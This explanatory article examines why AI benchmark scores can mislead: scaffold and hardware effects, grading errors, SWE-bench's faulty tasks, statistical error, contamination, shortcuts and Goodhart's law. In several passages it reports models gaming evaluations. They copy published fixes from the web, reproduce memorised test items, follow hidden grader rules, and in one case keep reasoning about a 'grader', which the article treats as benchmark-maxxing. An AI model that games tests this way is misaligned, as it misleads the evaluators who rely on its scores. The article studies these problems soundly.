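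The exceptions depended on which model was paired with which scaffold. With Qwen3.8-27B, a scaffold called OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points above one of them on the hard tasks. Qwen probably scored lower with OpenCode because OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. This happened in 34 of Qwen's attempts, 33 of which failed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect depends on the model. Across three scaffolds, GLM-5.3's scores varied by 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7, but Inkling's varied by 7.5.

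An evaluator therefore can't correct for the scaffold by adding or subtracting a standard amount. Giving A and B the same scaffold makes the test conditions equal, but the scaffold may still suit A better.

### Execution environment

Agents run programs as they work, so their scores depend on the computer they use. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic tested a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The same model scored 6 points higher with unlimited computing resources than when strictly limited to the recommended amount.

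Raising the limits to three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes, which fell from 5.8% of attempts to 2.1%. The score barely changed, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose faster than crashes fell, because the model could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing large software packages, which fails under tight limits, while others write the mathematical code themselves. The memory limit can therefore determine which model scores higher.

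The effect is smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the time and memory limits for version 4.0.

Internet access can raise scores because the solutions to many coding tasks are online. When Liu and Han first ran their tests with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix in 71% of attempts. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 tasks that it passed. When they blocked the site that hosts the solutions, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. Both teams then cut off all network access except the connection to the model.

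### Model provider

Evaluators usually use a model through a company that runs it on its own computers. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), many companies can offer the same model.

Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and kept everything else the same. Some providers rejected requests because there were too many, some returned empty replies, and some cut replies off sooner than they had advertised. For gpt-oss, the reasoning-effort setting did not reach one provider, so the model's scores there were the same at all three levels. Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers here, though it normally repeats a test until the errors are gone. The providers were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, a newer model, than established ones such as Qwen3, which is awkward because people most want scores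 for new models.

A more recent comparison, *Token Arena* (2026), covered 19 services offering the model gpt-oss-120B. The model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME mathematics exam ranged from 41.5% to 51.0% across these services. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that changing the software that runs a model often moved its accuracy by several points, although the models stayed in the same order in 19 of 20 comparisons. Those models were mostly far apart in accuracy, so the result is only weak evidence that closely matched models would keep their order.

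### Answer extraction and grading

Before marking a reply, the software has to find the answer in it. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so random guessing should give 25%, but Epoch AI measured 15% for the model Yi-34B-Chat. The model often failed to write its answer in the required form and got no marks for those questions.

Berriche and colleagues found that the choice of extraction rule affected eight of the ten models they tested. The median effect was 1.3 points, but the largest was 79.7. Evaluators must also decide how to treat unreadable answers. Suppose the software can read 60 of a model's 100 answers, and 45 of those are correct. The score is 45% if the evaluator counts unreadable answers as wrong, and 75% if the evaluator leaves them out.

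The answer key can be wrong too. Berriche and colleagues picked out questions on which most models' answers differed from the key, and an automated checker searched for evidence on 998 of them. It confirmed an error in the key for 238. These were suspicious questions, so the share of errors across all questions is probably much lower. A wrong key lowers the score of a model that gives the right answer and raises the score of one that gives the same wrong answer as the key.

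When answers are free text, evaluators often use a second AI model as the grader. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct answers, but also 10% of wrong ones. If a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, its recorded score is

0.95p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.85p

Models with true scores of 70% and 64% would get 69.5% and 64.4%. Each score is off by about half a point, but the gap shrinks from 6 points to 5.1. A model with a true score of 95% would get only 90.8%. If the grader is more lenient towards one model's style, the gap between models could instead grow or reverse.

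The only way to know a grader's error rates is to have people grade a sample of the same answers. AI models make mistakes when they judge technical work. In Dan and colleagues' study, AI-led audits flagged 200 coding tasks as defective, and software engineers rejected that judgment for 45 of them.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, which had been a standard measure of progress in coding, partly because of grading errors. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of problems that people reported in 12 Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the project's developers fixed the problem. Its solution must pass hidden tests that the developers wrote for their fix, and must not break anything that worked before.

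Some of those tests rejected correct solutions, and some reports were too vague. OpenAI therefore had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems. In August 2024 it published SWE-bench Verified, which contains the 500 problems that passed the review. Many developers quoted scores on it when they released new models.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were at fault, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

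- In 49, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 26, the tests checked for something the description had left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a fix for three.
- The other 7 had various faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. Even if all the others were sound, 82 faulty problems would be about 16% of the benchmark, compared with an earlier estimate of 5–10% mentioned in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model that solved every sound problem and no faulty ones would then score 83.6%, so a score of 80.9% left little room to measure improvement.

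OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or details of the problem's wording. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number.

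The two faults make each other worse. A strict test rejects most correct solutions, but a model that has memorized the original fix can still pass. Later, in Liu and Han's offline tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 422 of the 447 easier tasks and at least 36 of the 45 hardest, or at least 458 in total. Only 418 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are free of the faults that OpenAI found, so the model must have passed at least 40 of the faulty ones. We can't tell from the score whether it inferred the unstated requirements from the surrounding code or had memorized the fixes.

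In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, urged other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed". Researchers still use it for some purposes. Liu and Han, for example, used it to compare scaffolds.

The replacement had the same problem. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Dan and colleagues have since repaired 391 of the tasks and removed 89. They classified the main defect in 403 of these 480 tasks as one that could make correct solutions fail, and in 56 as one that made the task too easy. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remain.

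Repairing a benchmark does not always change how models rank. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points, but the order of the 19 agents tested barely changed. The faulty version could therefore still be used to compare agents (as a compass, in Koyejo's sense), but it was a poor certificate of an agent's ability.

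### Averaging and the standard error

Even with perfect grading, a score depends on which items happen to be in the benchmark. Suppose a model has a probability p of solving an item picked at random. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average result is p. The average of the squared results is also p, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, so the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n. The standard error of the score is the square root of that:

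√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 75% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/198), or about 3.1 points. The range within two standard errors of the score, which should cover the true value about 95% of the time, is 69% to 81%. Epoch AI's whole spread of 74% to 80% falls within that range.

Running the test again removes only some of this error. Suppose the model always solves 60% of the questions, never solves 10%, and has an even chance of solving each of the rest. Its average score is 75%, and only its results on the last group vary from run to run. Averaging many runs would reduce the standard error from 3.1 points to about 2.4. Reducing it further would require more questions.

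Scores still vary enough between runs to mislead. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that the score from a single run could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation.

If models A and B had each taken a different set of 500 tasks, their scores of 70% and 64% would have standard errors of about 2.0 and 2.1 points. Because these errors would be independent, their squares add, so the 6-point gap would have a standard error of 3.0 points and would be only just distinguishable from chance.

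The comparison is more precise if both models take the same 500 tasks, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores and this shared error mostly cancels. Suppose both solve 300 tasks, only A solves 50, only B solves 20, and neither solves 130. The 430 tasks on which they agree have no effect on the gap. The variance of the difference on one task is the share on which they disagree, minus the square of the gap:

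0.14 − 0.06² = 0.1364

Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.7 points. The same gap is now 3.6 standard errors, which is strong evidence that A is better at tasks like these under these conditions. An evaluator needs the results for each task to do this calculation, not just the two totals.

Even with this method, small benchmarks often miss real differences. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, they would detect a true difference of 13 points between scaffolds only about half the time. With 445 tasks, they would detect a difference of 5 points about four times in five.

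All these formulas assume that the items are independent. In the full SWE-bench, 850 of the 2,294 tasks come from one project, Django, according to Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. A model that knows Django well will tend to do well on all of them, so they provide less information than 850 unrelated tasks would. If items come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of r, the variance is larger by a factor of

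1 + (m − 1)r

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The standard error of A's score rises from 2.0 points to 3.4.

The evaluator also has to choose how to weight the questions. If a model gets 90% of 900 recall questions and 30% of 100 analysis questions, it scores 84% if every question counts equally and 60% if the two types count equally. Both scores are correct but measure different things, so the standard error doesn't reflect the difference between them.

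### Missing set-up details

To judge whether two scores are comparable, a reader needs to know how each evaluator handled these stages. On its page *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the EvalEval Coalition, an international group of researchers, asks developers to disclose the sampling settings, the reasoning budget, the maximum output length, the harness and its version, how the software handles long conversations, the test set, and the number of attempts.

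Few reports meet this standard. Of the 134,652 results covered by the live figures in EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, 78% omit at least one relevant item. The items most often missing are the output length (77%) and the sampling settings (76%), either of which can change a score even when the model stays the same.

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the coalition's June paper, reported that 96.5% of 50,461 results lacked at least one detail. The live page gives a lower figure, but the paper used a different list of details, so the difference does not show that reporting has improved. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both published a score for the same model and benchmark, the developers had disclosed none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators had disclosed 16.6% of them on average.

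Only 1.8% of the model-benchmark pairs in the June data had scores from more than one party. Of 181 sets of results in which several organisations reported the same measure, 94 contained a disagreement of more than 5%. Without the set-up details, readers cannot work out which stage caused a disagreement.

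## From a score to ability in the domain tested

Suppose two laboratories agree on every detail of the set-up, and model A really solves 70% of the 500 coding tasks and model B 64%. To conclude that A is better at programming, we still have to assume that the tasks represent programming, that neither model has seen them before, that solving them takes programming skill, and that both models used their full ability. If a model did not, for whatever reason, its score will understate its ability however good the tasks are.

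A model can also score above its ability. Suppose it gets a share s of the tasks right by some route other than programming skill, such as remembering the published fix, and solves a share a of the remaining tasks by skill. Its score is

s + (1 − s)a

If model A gets 40% of the tasks right without using programming skill and solves 50% of the rest, it scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. If model B gets only 10% right without using programming skill and solves 60% of the rest, it scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 64%. A scores higher even though B is the better programmer.

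### Whether the items represent the domain

To check whether a benchmark represents a domain, evaluators can compare it with items that other people drew independently from the same domain. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) did this for MMLU, a large set of English multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects that evaluators often machine-translate to test models in other languages. The researchers tested 29 models on the translated questions in five Nordic and Baltic languages and on six benchmarks that people had written in those languages.

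They used a coefficient to measure how well the rankings agreed. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For exams that cover much the same curriculum as MMLU, it reached 0.89, so the two tests put about 19 in 20 pairs of models in the same order. For questions about Swedish people and events, it was 0.51, or about three pairs in four.

Even the figure of 0.51 may make the translated test look better than it is, because the models ranged from very small to very large, and large models tend to do better on any test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore tested whether the translated score added any information beyond a model's size and its command of the language. For the Swedish university entrance and professional exams, it explained a further 12.8% of the variation in scores (95% confidence interval 3.8% to 25.3%). For the questions about Sweden, any added information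 was indistinguishable from chance. Those questions were also the only ones without multiple-choice options, so the format may explain part of the difference.

In medicine, researchers could test this link by giving the same models an exam and a set of realistic clinical tasks. Exam questions are much easier to collect than clinical tasks, but a good exam result is weak evidence about clinical work until someone has made the comparison. Thellmann and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Alaa and colleagues, who concluded that high benchmark scores do not predict real-world performance.

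### Whether the model has met the items before

Researchers call it contamination when test items, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this happens. Developers who collect text from the web may pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. They may also train on collections of questions and answers that resemble the benchmark, and some developers include its items deliberately. Developers can filter out exact copies, but paraphrases and translations often get through.

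*CoEval* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. The researchers trained a very small model to memorise 200 public science questions and compared it with GPT-4o mini, a stronger model they had not trained on those questions. They then gave both models 100 newly generated questions of the same kind.

| | Memorised questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% |

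The public questions were probably in GPT-4o mini's training data too, since they are old and popular. It scored 3.5 points lower on the new questions, either because it had memorised some of the public ones or because the new ones were harder. Even if the whole 3.5 points came from difficulty, memorisation would still have to account for about 22 points of the small model's fall. With only 100 questions, GPT-4o mini's 7-point lead on the new set could be due to chance, but the small model's fall is far too large for that.

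Writing new test items takes a lot of work, so evaluators sometimes alter old ones. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 coding tasks and updated the tests to match. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), other researchers repeated the comparison between original and altered tasks with two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. The lower scores could mean that the models already knew the original tasks, or that the altered tasks are harder. The comparison didn't include a model known never to have seen the originals, whose scores would have shown whether the altered tasks are harder.

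The same researchers found more direct evidence by testing four base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test, in order and with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and copied a misspelling of "example" from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

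The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the whole question and the official answer matched. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek lost only 1.5 points, and a third model, Hy3-preview-Base, lost 1.3.

This penalty is too harsh to give a good estimate of ability, because the model might have solved many of the leaked items without having seen them. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, ERNIE leaked 80.1% of the items, and the penalty cut its score from 91.2% to 17.2%. It could score points only on the other 19.9% of items, so it got about 86% of those right. On OpenBookQA, a science test, the same calculation gives 97%. ERNIE may therefore be much better than its last place suggests. But a model that has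 seen four-fifths of a test has probably seen the rest, so the remaining items are not a clean test either, and measuring ERNIE's ability would require new questions.

*The Benchmark Ceiling (2026)* argues that easy items are more likely to leak than hard ones written by specialists, so the hard items keep more of their value. The results for ERNIE fit this poorly, because it reproduced 35% of one version of GPQA, the graduate-level science test, but nothing from some much easier benchmarks.

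Agents can also learn the hidden tests used to grade their work. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-voice harmony in the style of Bach, without specifying how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it stated all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. It listed at least one such unstated rule on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. These counts come from an AI judge and may include rules the model guessed, such as the usual range of a soprano. Schaeffer and Räuker found stronger evidence when they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and K3.1 still followed the hidden rule.

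Evaluators can guard against leaks by keeping some items private, but comparisons of scores on public and private items are easy to misread. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of current Australian clinical policy, has 30 public items and 112 private ones. On average, 28 models scored 3.8 points lower on the public items, whereas leaks would raise scores on those items. But the public items may be harder, which could hide an advantage from having seen them, and *AusClinBench* does not treat the result as a test of contamination. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out that using recent material does not guarantee a clean test either, because new questions can repeat old ones.

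### Whether success requires the skill

A model that has never seen an item may still answer it correctly without the skill the item is supposed to test. Researchers call this a shortcut. The usual check is to remove something a person would need to answer the item, then see how far the score falls.

Medical image questions are useful for checking whether a score reflects ability, because nobody should be able to interpret an image without seeing it. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) used 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. With the images, GPT-5 scored 66% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67%. Without them, most models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it often refused to answer, which is the right response when the image is missing but earns no marks.

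Some of the clues are in the wording. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from medical image benchmarks without changing the medical content or the correct option. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points when they removed differences in length between the options, by 4.8 when they removed words about position, and by 3.5 when they removed conspicuous or absolute words.

Careful design reduces shortcuts but may not eliminate them. *NeuroQA* (2026), a brain-scan benchmark, balances the yes and no answers and removes question templates that nearly always had the same answer. Guessing would score 39.5% on it. Answering from the text of the questions alone still scores 49.4%, about the same as the 48.9% that clinicians averaged on a sample of 100 items. A model could therefore match the clinicians on this benchmark without using the scans.

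A high score without the image shows that the questions allow a shortcut, but not that the model takes it when the image is there. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) covers some models that do rely on the X-ray. When given random noise or an unrelated photograph instead, these models always answered "no" when asked whether the image showed a particular abnormality. If "no" is correct for 60% of such questions, they score 60% without an X-ray. A better check is to swap in another patient's X-ray. If the answer changes to fit the new image, the model is using it.

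For coding agents, the shortcut is to look up the published fix. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that this accounted for 63% of one Claude model's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro.

### Goodhart's law

Developers choose their training methods, and which version of a model to release, partly by benchmark scores, so they tend to keep whatever raises the score, whether or not it raises ability. This makes leaks and shortcuts more harmful than they would be if they were accidents that affected all models equally.

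The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco compare AI benchmarks with school tests that lead teachers to teach to the test.

Selecting a model by its score weakens the score as a proxy for ability. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score. The versions differ in ability and in how well they exploit the benchmark, and each of these has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the released version will, on average, score about 7.9 points above the mean, and half of that lead will come from ability.

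Now suppose the developer tries methods that vary more in how well they exploit the benchmark, so that this standard deviation rises to 6 points. The winner's lead grows to about 12.5 points, but only 2.5 come from ability. The released model scores higher than before but has less ability. Training can widen the gap between score and ability more than selection alone can, because it can create new ways to exploit the benchmark.

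Random error also makes the best of 20 scores too high, since the top-scoring model was probably lucky. Running that model again removes this bias, but a model that recognises the items or has learned what the grader rewards will get the same high score each time. To detect this, evaluators need items that the developer's choices could not have influenced.

Developers can exploit a benchmark without training on its items. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes a model whose public coding scores matched those of the leading models, but which performed like an older model on the company's biology tests. Its reasoning often mentioned a "grader", even when there was none. The lower biology scores prove little by themselves, because the model may be better at coding than at biology. But the references to a grader suggest that the model learned in training to look for what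 earns marks.

However, gains often carry over to tests that developers have not seen. *GIM* (2026) estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately on public and private items. The two estimates correlated at about 0.97, and no model did noticeably better on the public items. Models also stayed in the same order on the altered coding tasks and the new ImageNet photographs.

But the models in *GIM* covered a wide range of ability, so the high correlation is weaker evidence about models of similar ability. The public items may also become less useful as later models train on them. Gasser and colleagues call the decay of benchmarks inevitable, which is a stronger claim than these results support. How fast a benchmark decays depends on how hard developers try to raise their scores on it and whether they can see the items.

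### Ability as a disposition

New, private and shortcut-free items would make a score of 70% more trustworthy, but it would still be unclear what quantity it is 70% of. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that an average score is the wrong kind of number for measuring an ability.

Voudouris and colleagues ask readers to imagine measuring the temperature of a cup of tea without any theory of how things expand when heated. Someone gathers several glass tubes of unknown liquids, each with one mark, a piece of chocolate, and two people's hands. They dip each into the tea and note whether the liquid passes the mark, the chocolate melts, or the person flinches. Five of the eight tests are positive, so they record the temperature as "62.5%". Hotter tea would tend to get a higher number, but a different set of objects would give a different number,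 and nobody could use the 62.5% to predict how the tea would affect an object outside the set. Voudouris and colleagues think a score of 62.5% on a mathematics benchmark has the same faults.

On their account, an ability is a disposition, a property that concerns what something would do under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. To measure its fragility, one finds out how the chance of breaking rises with the force of the blow. Likewise, a model's ability at arithmetic is the relation between the demands of a problem and the model's chance of solving it:

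P(success | demands of the task, properties of the system)

They propose four steps for measuring this relation:

1. Define the system. A model on its own, the same model with tools, and a product with safety filters have different abilities, just as a glass in a padded box is harder to break than the glass alone.
2. Form a hypothesis about what makes the tasks hard. For arithmetic, this might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how often one has to carry a digit.
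3. Measure those demands without looking at how models perform. If "hard" just means that models fail, it is circular to say that a model failed because the problem was hard.
4. Vary the demands and record how often the model succeeds. The result is a curve, which one can summarise by, for example, the largest number of steps at which the model still usually succeeds.

A plausible hypothesis in step 2 can be wrong. In a benchmark on Indian financial rules, 406 questions were labelled easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps they required. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only 3 of 12 models. Only 64 of the questions were hard, so chance could explain some of the exceptions, but probably not all nine. Either something other than the number of steps made these questions difficult for models, or the labels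 covered too narrow a range.

The tea example is persuasive about what an average leaves out, but Voudouris and colleagues go too far when they deny that such a number measures temperature in any scientific sense. If the same eight objects always respond in the same order as tea gets hotter, the number that respond ranks cups of tea by temperature. That is an ordinal measurement, like a thermoscope reading, and scientists learned a great deal from thermoscopes before they had a theory of heat. Someone who only wants to know whether one AI system is better than another may not need a curve.

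They also hope to use such curves to predict behaviour beyond the range anyone can test, such as on tasks too hard for people to check or too dangerous to try. They compare this to how engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. Engineers can do this because they have well-tested theories of how materials fail. Without a similar theory, a curve may stop being accurate just beyond the last test, as Gmelin's thermometer did when the mercury froze. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no such theory yet.

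### The ADeLe demand scales

The most developed attempt to measure demands in this way is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) defines 18 scales for what a task requires. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the task is and how much work it involves, which make a task harder without requiring more skill. A separate measure records how hard it is to guess the answer.

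Each scale runs from 0, for tasks that do not require the ability, to 5 or more. In natural science, for instance, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate knowledge. The model GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks using written descriptions of the levels. Five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 item-and-scale pairs, and the ratings they agreed on mostly matched GPT-4o's.

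To find a model's ability on one scale, the group took the items on which no other demand was higher and plotted the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the natural science items correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Adding many copies of the level 5 items would lower the score below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change.

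The scales can explain scores that otherwise look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on a set of hard olympiad problems, although all three are presented as tests of reasoning. The model's abilities on the reasoning scales are above 4. A typical GSM8K item is at level 2 or lower on those scales, while the olympiad problems are at around 4 or 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than the olympiad problems but much more scientific knowledge.

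Zhou and colleagues also used the scales to check what benchmarks measure. They required a benchmark to cover a wide range of levels on the abilities it is meant to test (an average of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1) and to average below 2 on everything else. No benchmark did well on both counts. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, met the first requirement only for attention, because its main difficulty is finding the right details in a long patient record. According to a later summary by the ADeLe Team, nine of 14 benchmarks failed the first requirement for every ability they were meant to test.

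That result is less serious than it seems. A benchmark whose items all require logical reasoning at level 4 would fail because the standard deviation of those levels would be 0, yet nobody could pass the benchmark without reasoning. Its scores would still be evidence about reasoning at level 4, even though they couldn't be used to draw a curve.

### How well ADeLe predicts success

If the scales capture what makes tasks hard, they should help predict which new items a model will solve. For each of 15 models, the group trained a simple statistical program to predict success from an item's demand levels. They then compared pairs of items, one the model had solved and one it had not, and measured how often the program gave the solved item the higher chance of success. Guessing would order a pair correctly half the time, and so would using the model's average score, which gives every item the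 same chance.

| Items to predict | Solved item ranked higher | Average error in the predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 84% | 1 point |
| Items from new tasks | 81% | 2 points |
| Items from new benchmarks | 75% | 4 points |

A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did as well on familiar tasks as the program that used demand levels. It did worse on new tasks, where it scored 79%, and the gap was larger on new benchmarks. The researchers conclude that the language model had learned quirks of particular benchmarks, which is a reasonable explanation. The program that used demand levels also took about 4 seconds to train on a laptop processor, while the language model took about 300 hours on a graphics chip.

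These are good results for predicting single items, but they support the demand levels more than the 18 abilities. The program uses the demands directly, not the ability estimates. It also uses the measures of unusualness, workload and guessability, which Zhou and colleagues expect to account for a substantial part of its success. They also removed about 12% of the items because two AI graders disagreed about whether an answer was right, so the program was tested only on answers that were easy to mark.

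### Whether ADeLe escapes the objections

ADeLe addresses the complaint that a score depends on the mix of items. Its estimate of a model's ability also doesn't depend on which other models take the test, unlike estimates from methods that infer difficulty from which models fail. ADeLe only partly meets Voudouris and colleagues' other requirements.

The demands may not be independent of performance. GPT-4o rated the items and was also one of the 15 models tested, and its successes were the easiest to predict. If it tends to give higher ratings to items it is likely to get wrong, some of the circularity returns. The group repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3, which was not among the models tested, and the predictions were about as good. This greatly reduces the worry, though two language models trained on similar text may rate difficulty in similar ways.

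Another question is whether the 18 scales are the right ones. Zhou and colleagues found that two other ways of classifying tasks predicted success less well. But the ADeLe Team writes that the initial choice of categories matters little, as long as predictive models are then built and used to select the categories that work. If many sets of categories can predict success, good predictions do not show that models have these 18 abilities in particular. That question would remain open on Borsboom and colleagues' causal account of validity.

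The ratings also don't establish how much more demanding one level is than another. Zhou and colleagues describe the scales as ratio scales, so that a task at level 6 would be twice as demanding as one at level 3. They base this on a rule of thumb that about one person in 10 can solve a level 2 item, one in 100 a level 3 item, and so on, and they leave proper calibration to future work. Until then, it is safest to use the levels only to rank tasks by how demanding they are. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes an attempt to calibrate the levels using people's actual success rates. The people who took those tests do not represent the world's population, so the researchers used a language model to help estimate how that population would have done, which adds another link that needs checking.

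The scales are weakest for the best models. The battery has very few items at level 5, and the strongest models tested, from 2024, solved many of them. To estimate an ability above 5, the group has to extend the curve past the data, which it does by assuming that every model's success rate is close to zero at level 20. This assumed point gets half of the total weight when the group fits the curve. The ability estimates for stronger models therefore depend heavily on an assumption about a level for which no items exist.

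## From many benchmarks to one number for general ability

Even if model A really is the better programmer, it may not be the better model overall. The next link in the chain is the assumption that models that program better are usually better at other things too. Researchers can check this assumption against scores for hundreds of models on dozens of benchmarks. Some have also combined those scores into one number for each model.

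### Why scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compared the scores of openly available models on 19 reasoning tasks. Scores on every pair of tasks were positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.64. Two tasks that require recalling details from a list had a correlation of 0.93. The lowest correlation, 0.11, was between a task about sports and one about working out who is lying.

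Psychologists have known of a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor, *g*, lies behind it. The standard tool for studying such patterns is factor analysis, which *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies to language models. It splits each score into a part that the benchmark shares with others and a part peculiar to that benchmark. In the simplest version, with every score rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,

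score on benchmark i = λᵢg + eᵢ

Here g is the model's position on the general factor, and eᵢ is the part of the score specific to benchmark i. The loading λᵢ is the correlation between benchmark i and the factor. If the specific parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between benchmarks i and j is λᵢλⱼ.

Suppose the correlations between three benchmarks are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduce them exactly, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Squaring the loadings shows that the factor accounts for 81%, 64% and 49% of the variation in the three benchmarks' scores. Fitting three correlations with three loadings proves little, but a fourth benchmark provides a test because it adds three correlations and only one loading. If two coding benchmarks then correlate more strongly than their loadings predict, the analyst needs a second factor, perhaps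 one for coding.

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme ways to interpret benchmark scores. One is to treat each benchmark on a leaderboard as a separate ability, which assumes that the benchmarks are uncorrelated. That assumption is clearly false. The other is to use a single factor to account for everything the benchmarks share.

### One factor or several

Studies disagree about how close the truth is to that second extreme. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) each find one factor, while *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) keeps three and Kearns keeps five. Kearns also summarises two earlier studies, one by Burnell and colleagues and one by Ilić and Gignac.

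| Study | Data | Factors kept | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 1 | 90% of all variation |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 1 | 75% of all variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 2 | 66% of all variation |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks | 3 | Almost 70% of all variation |
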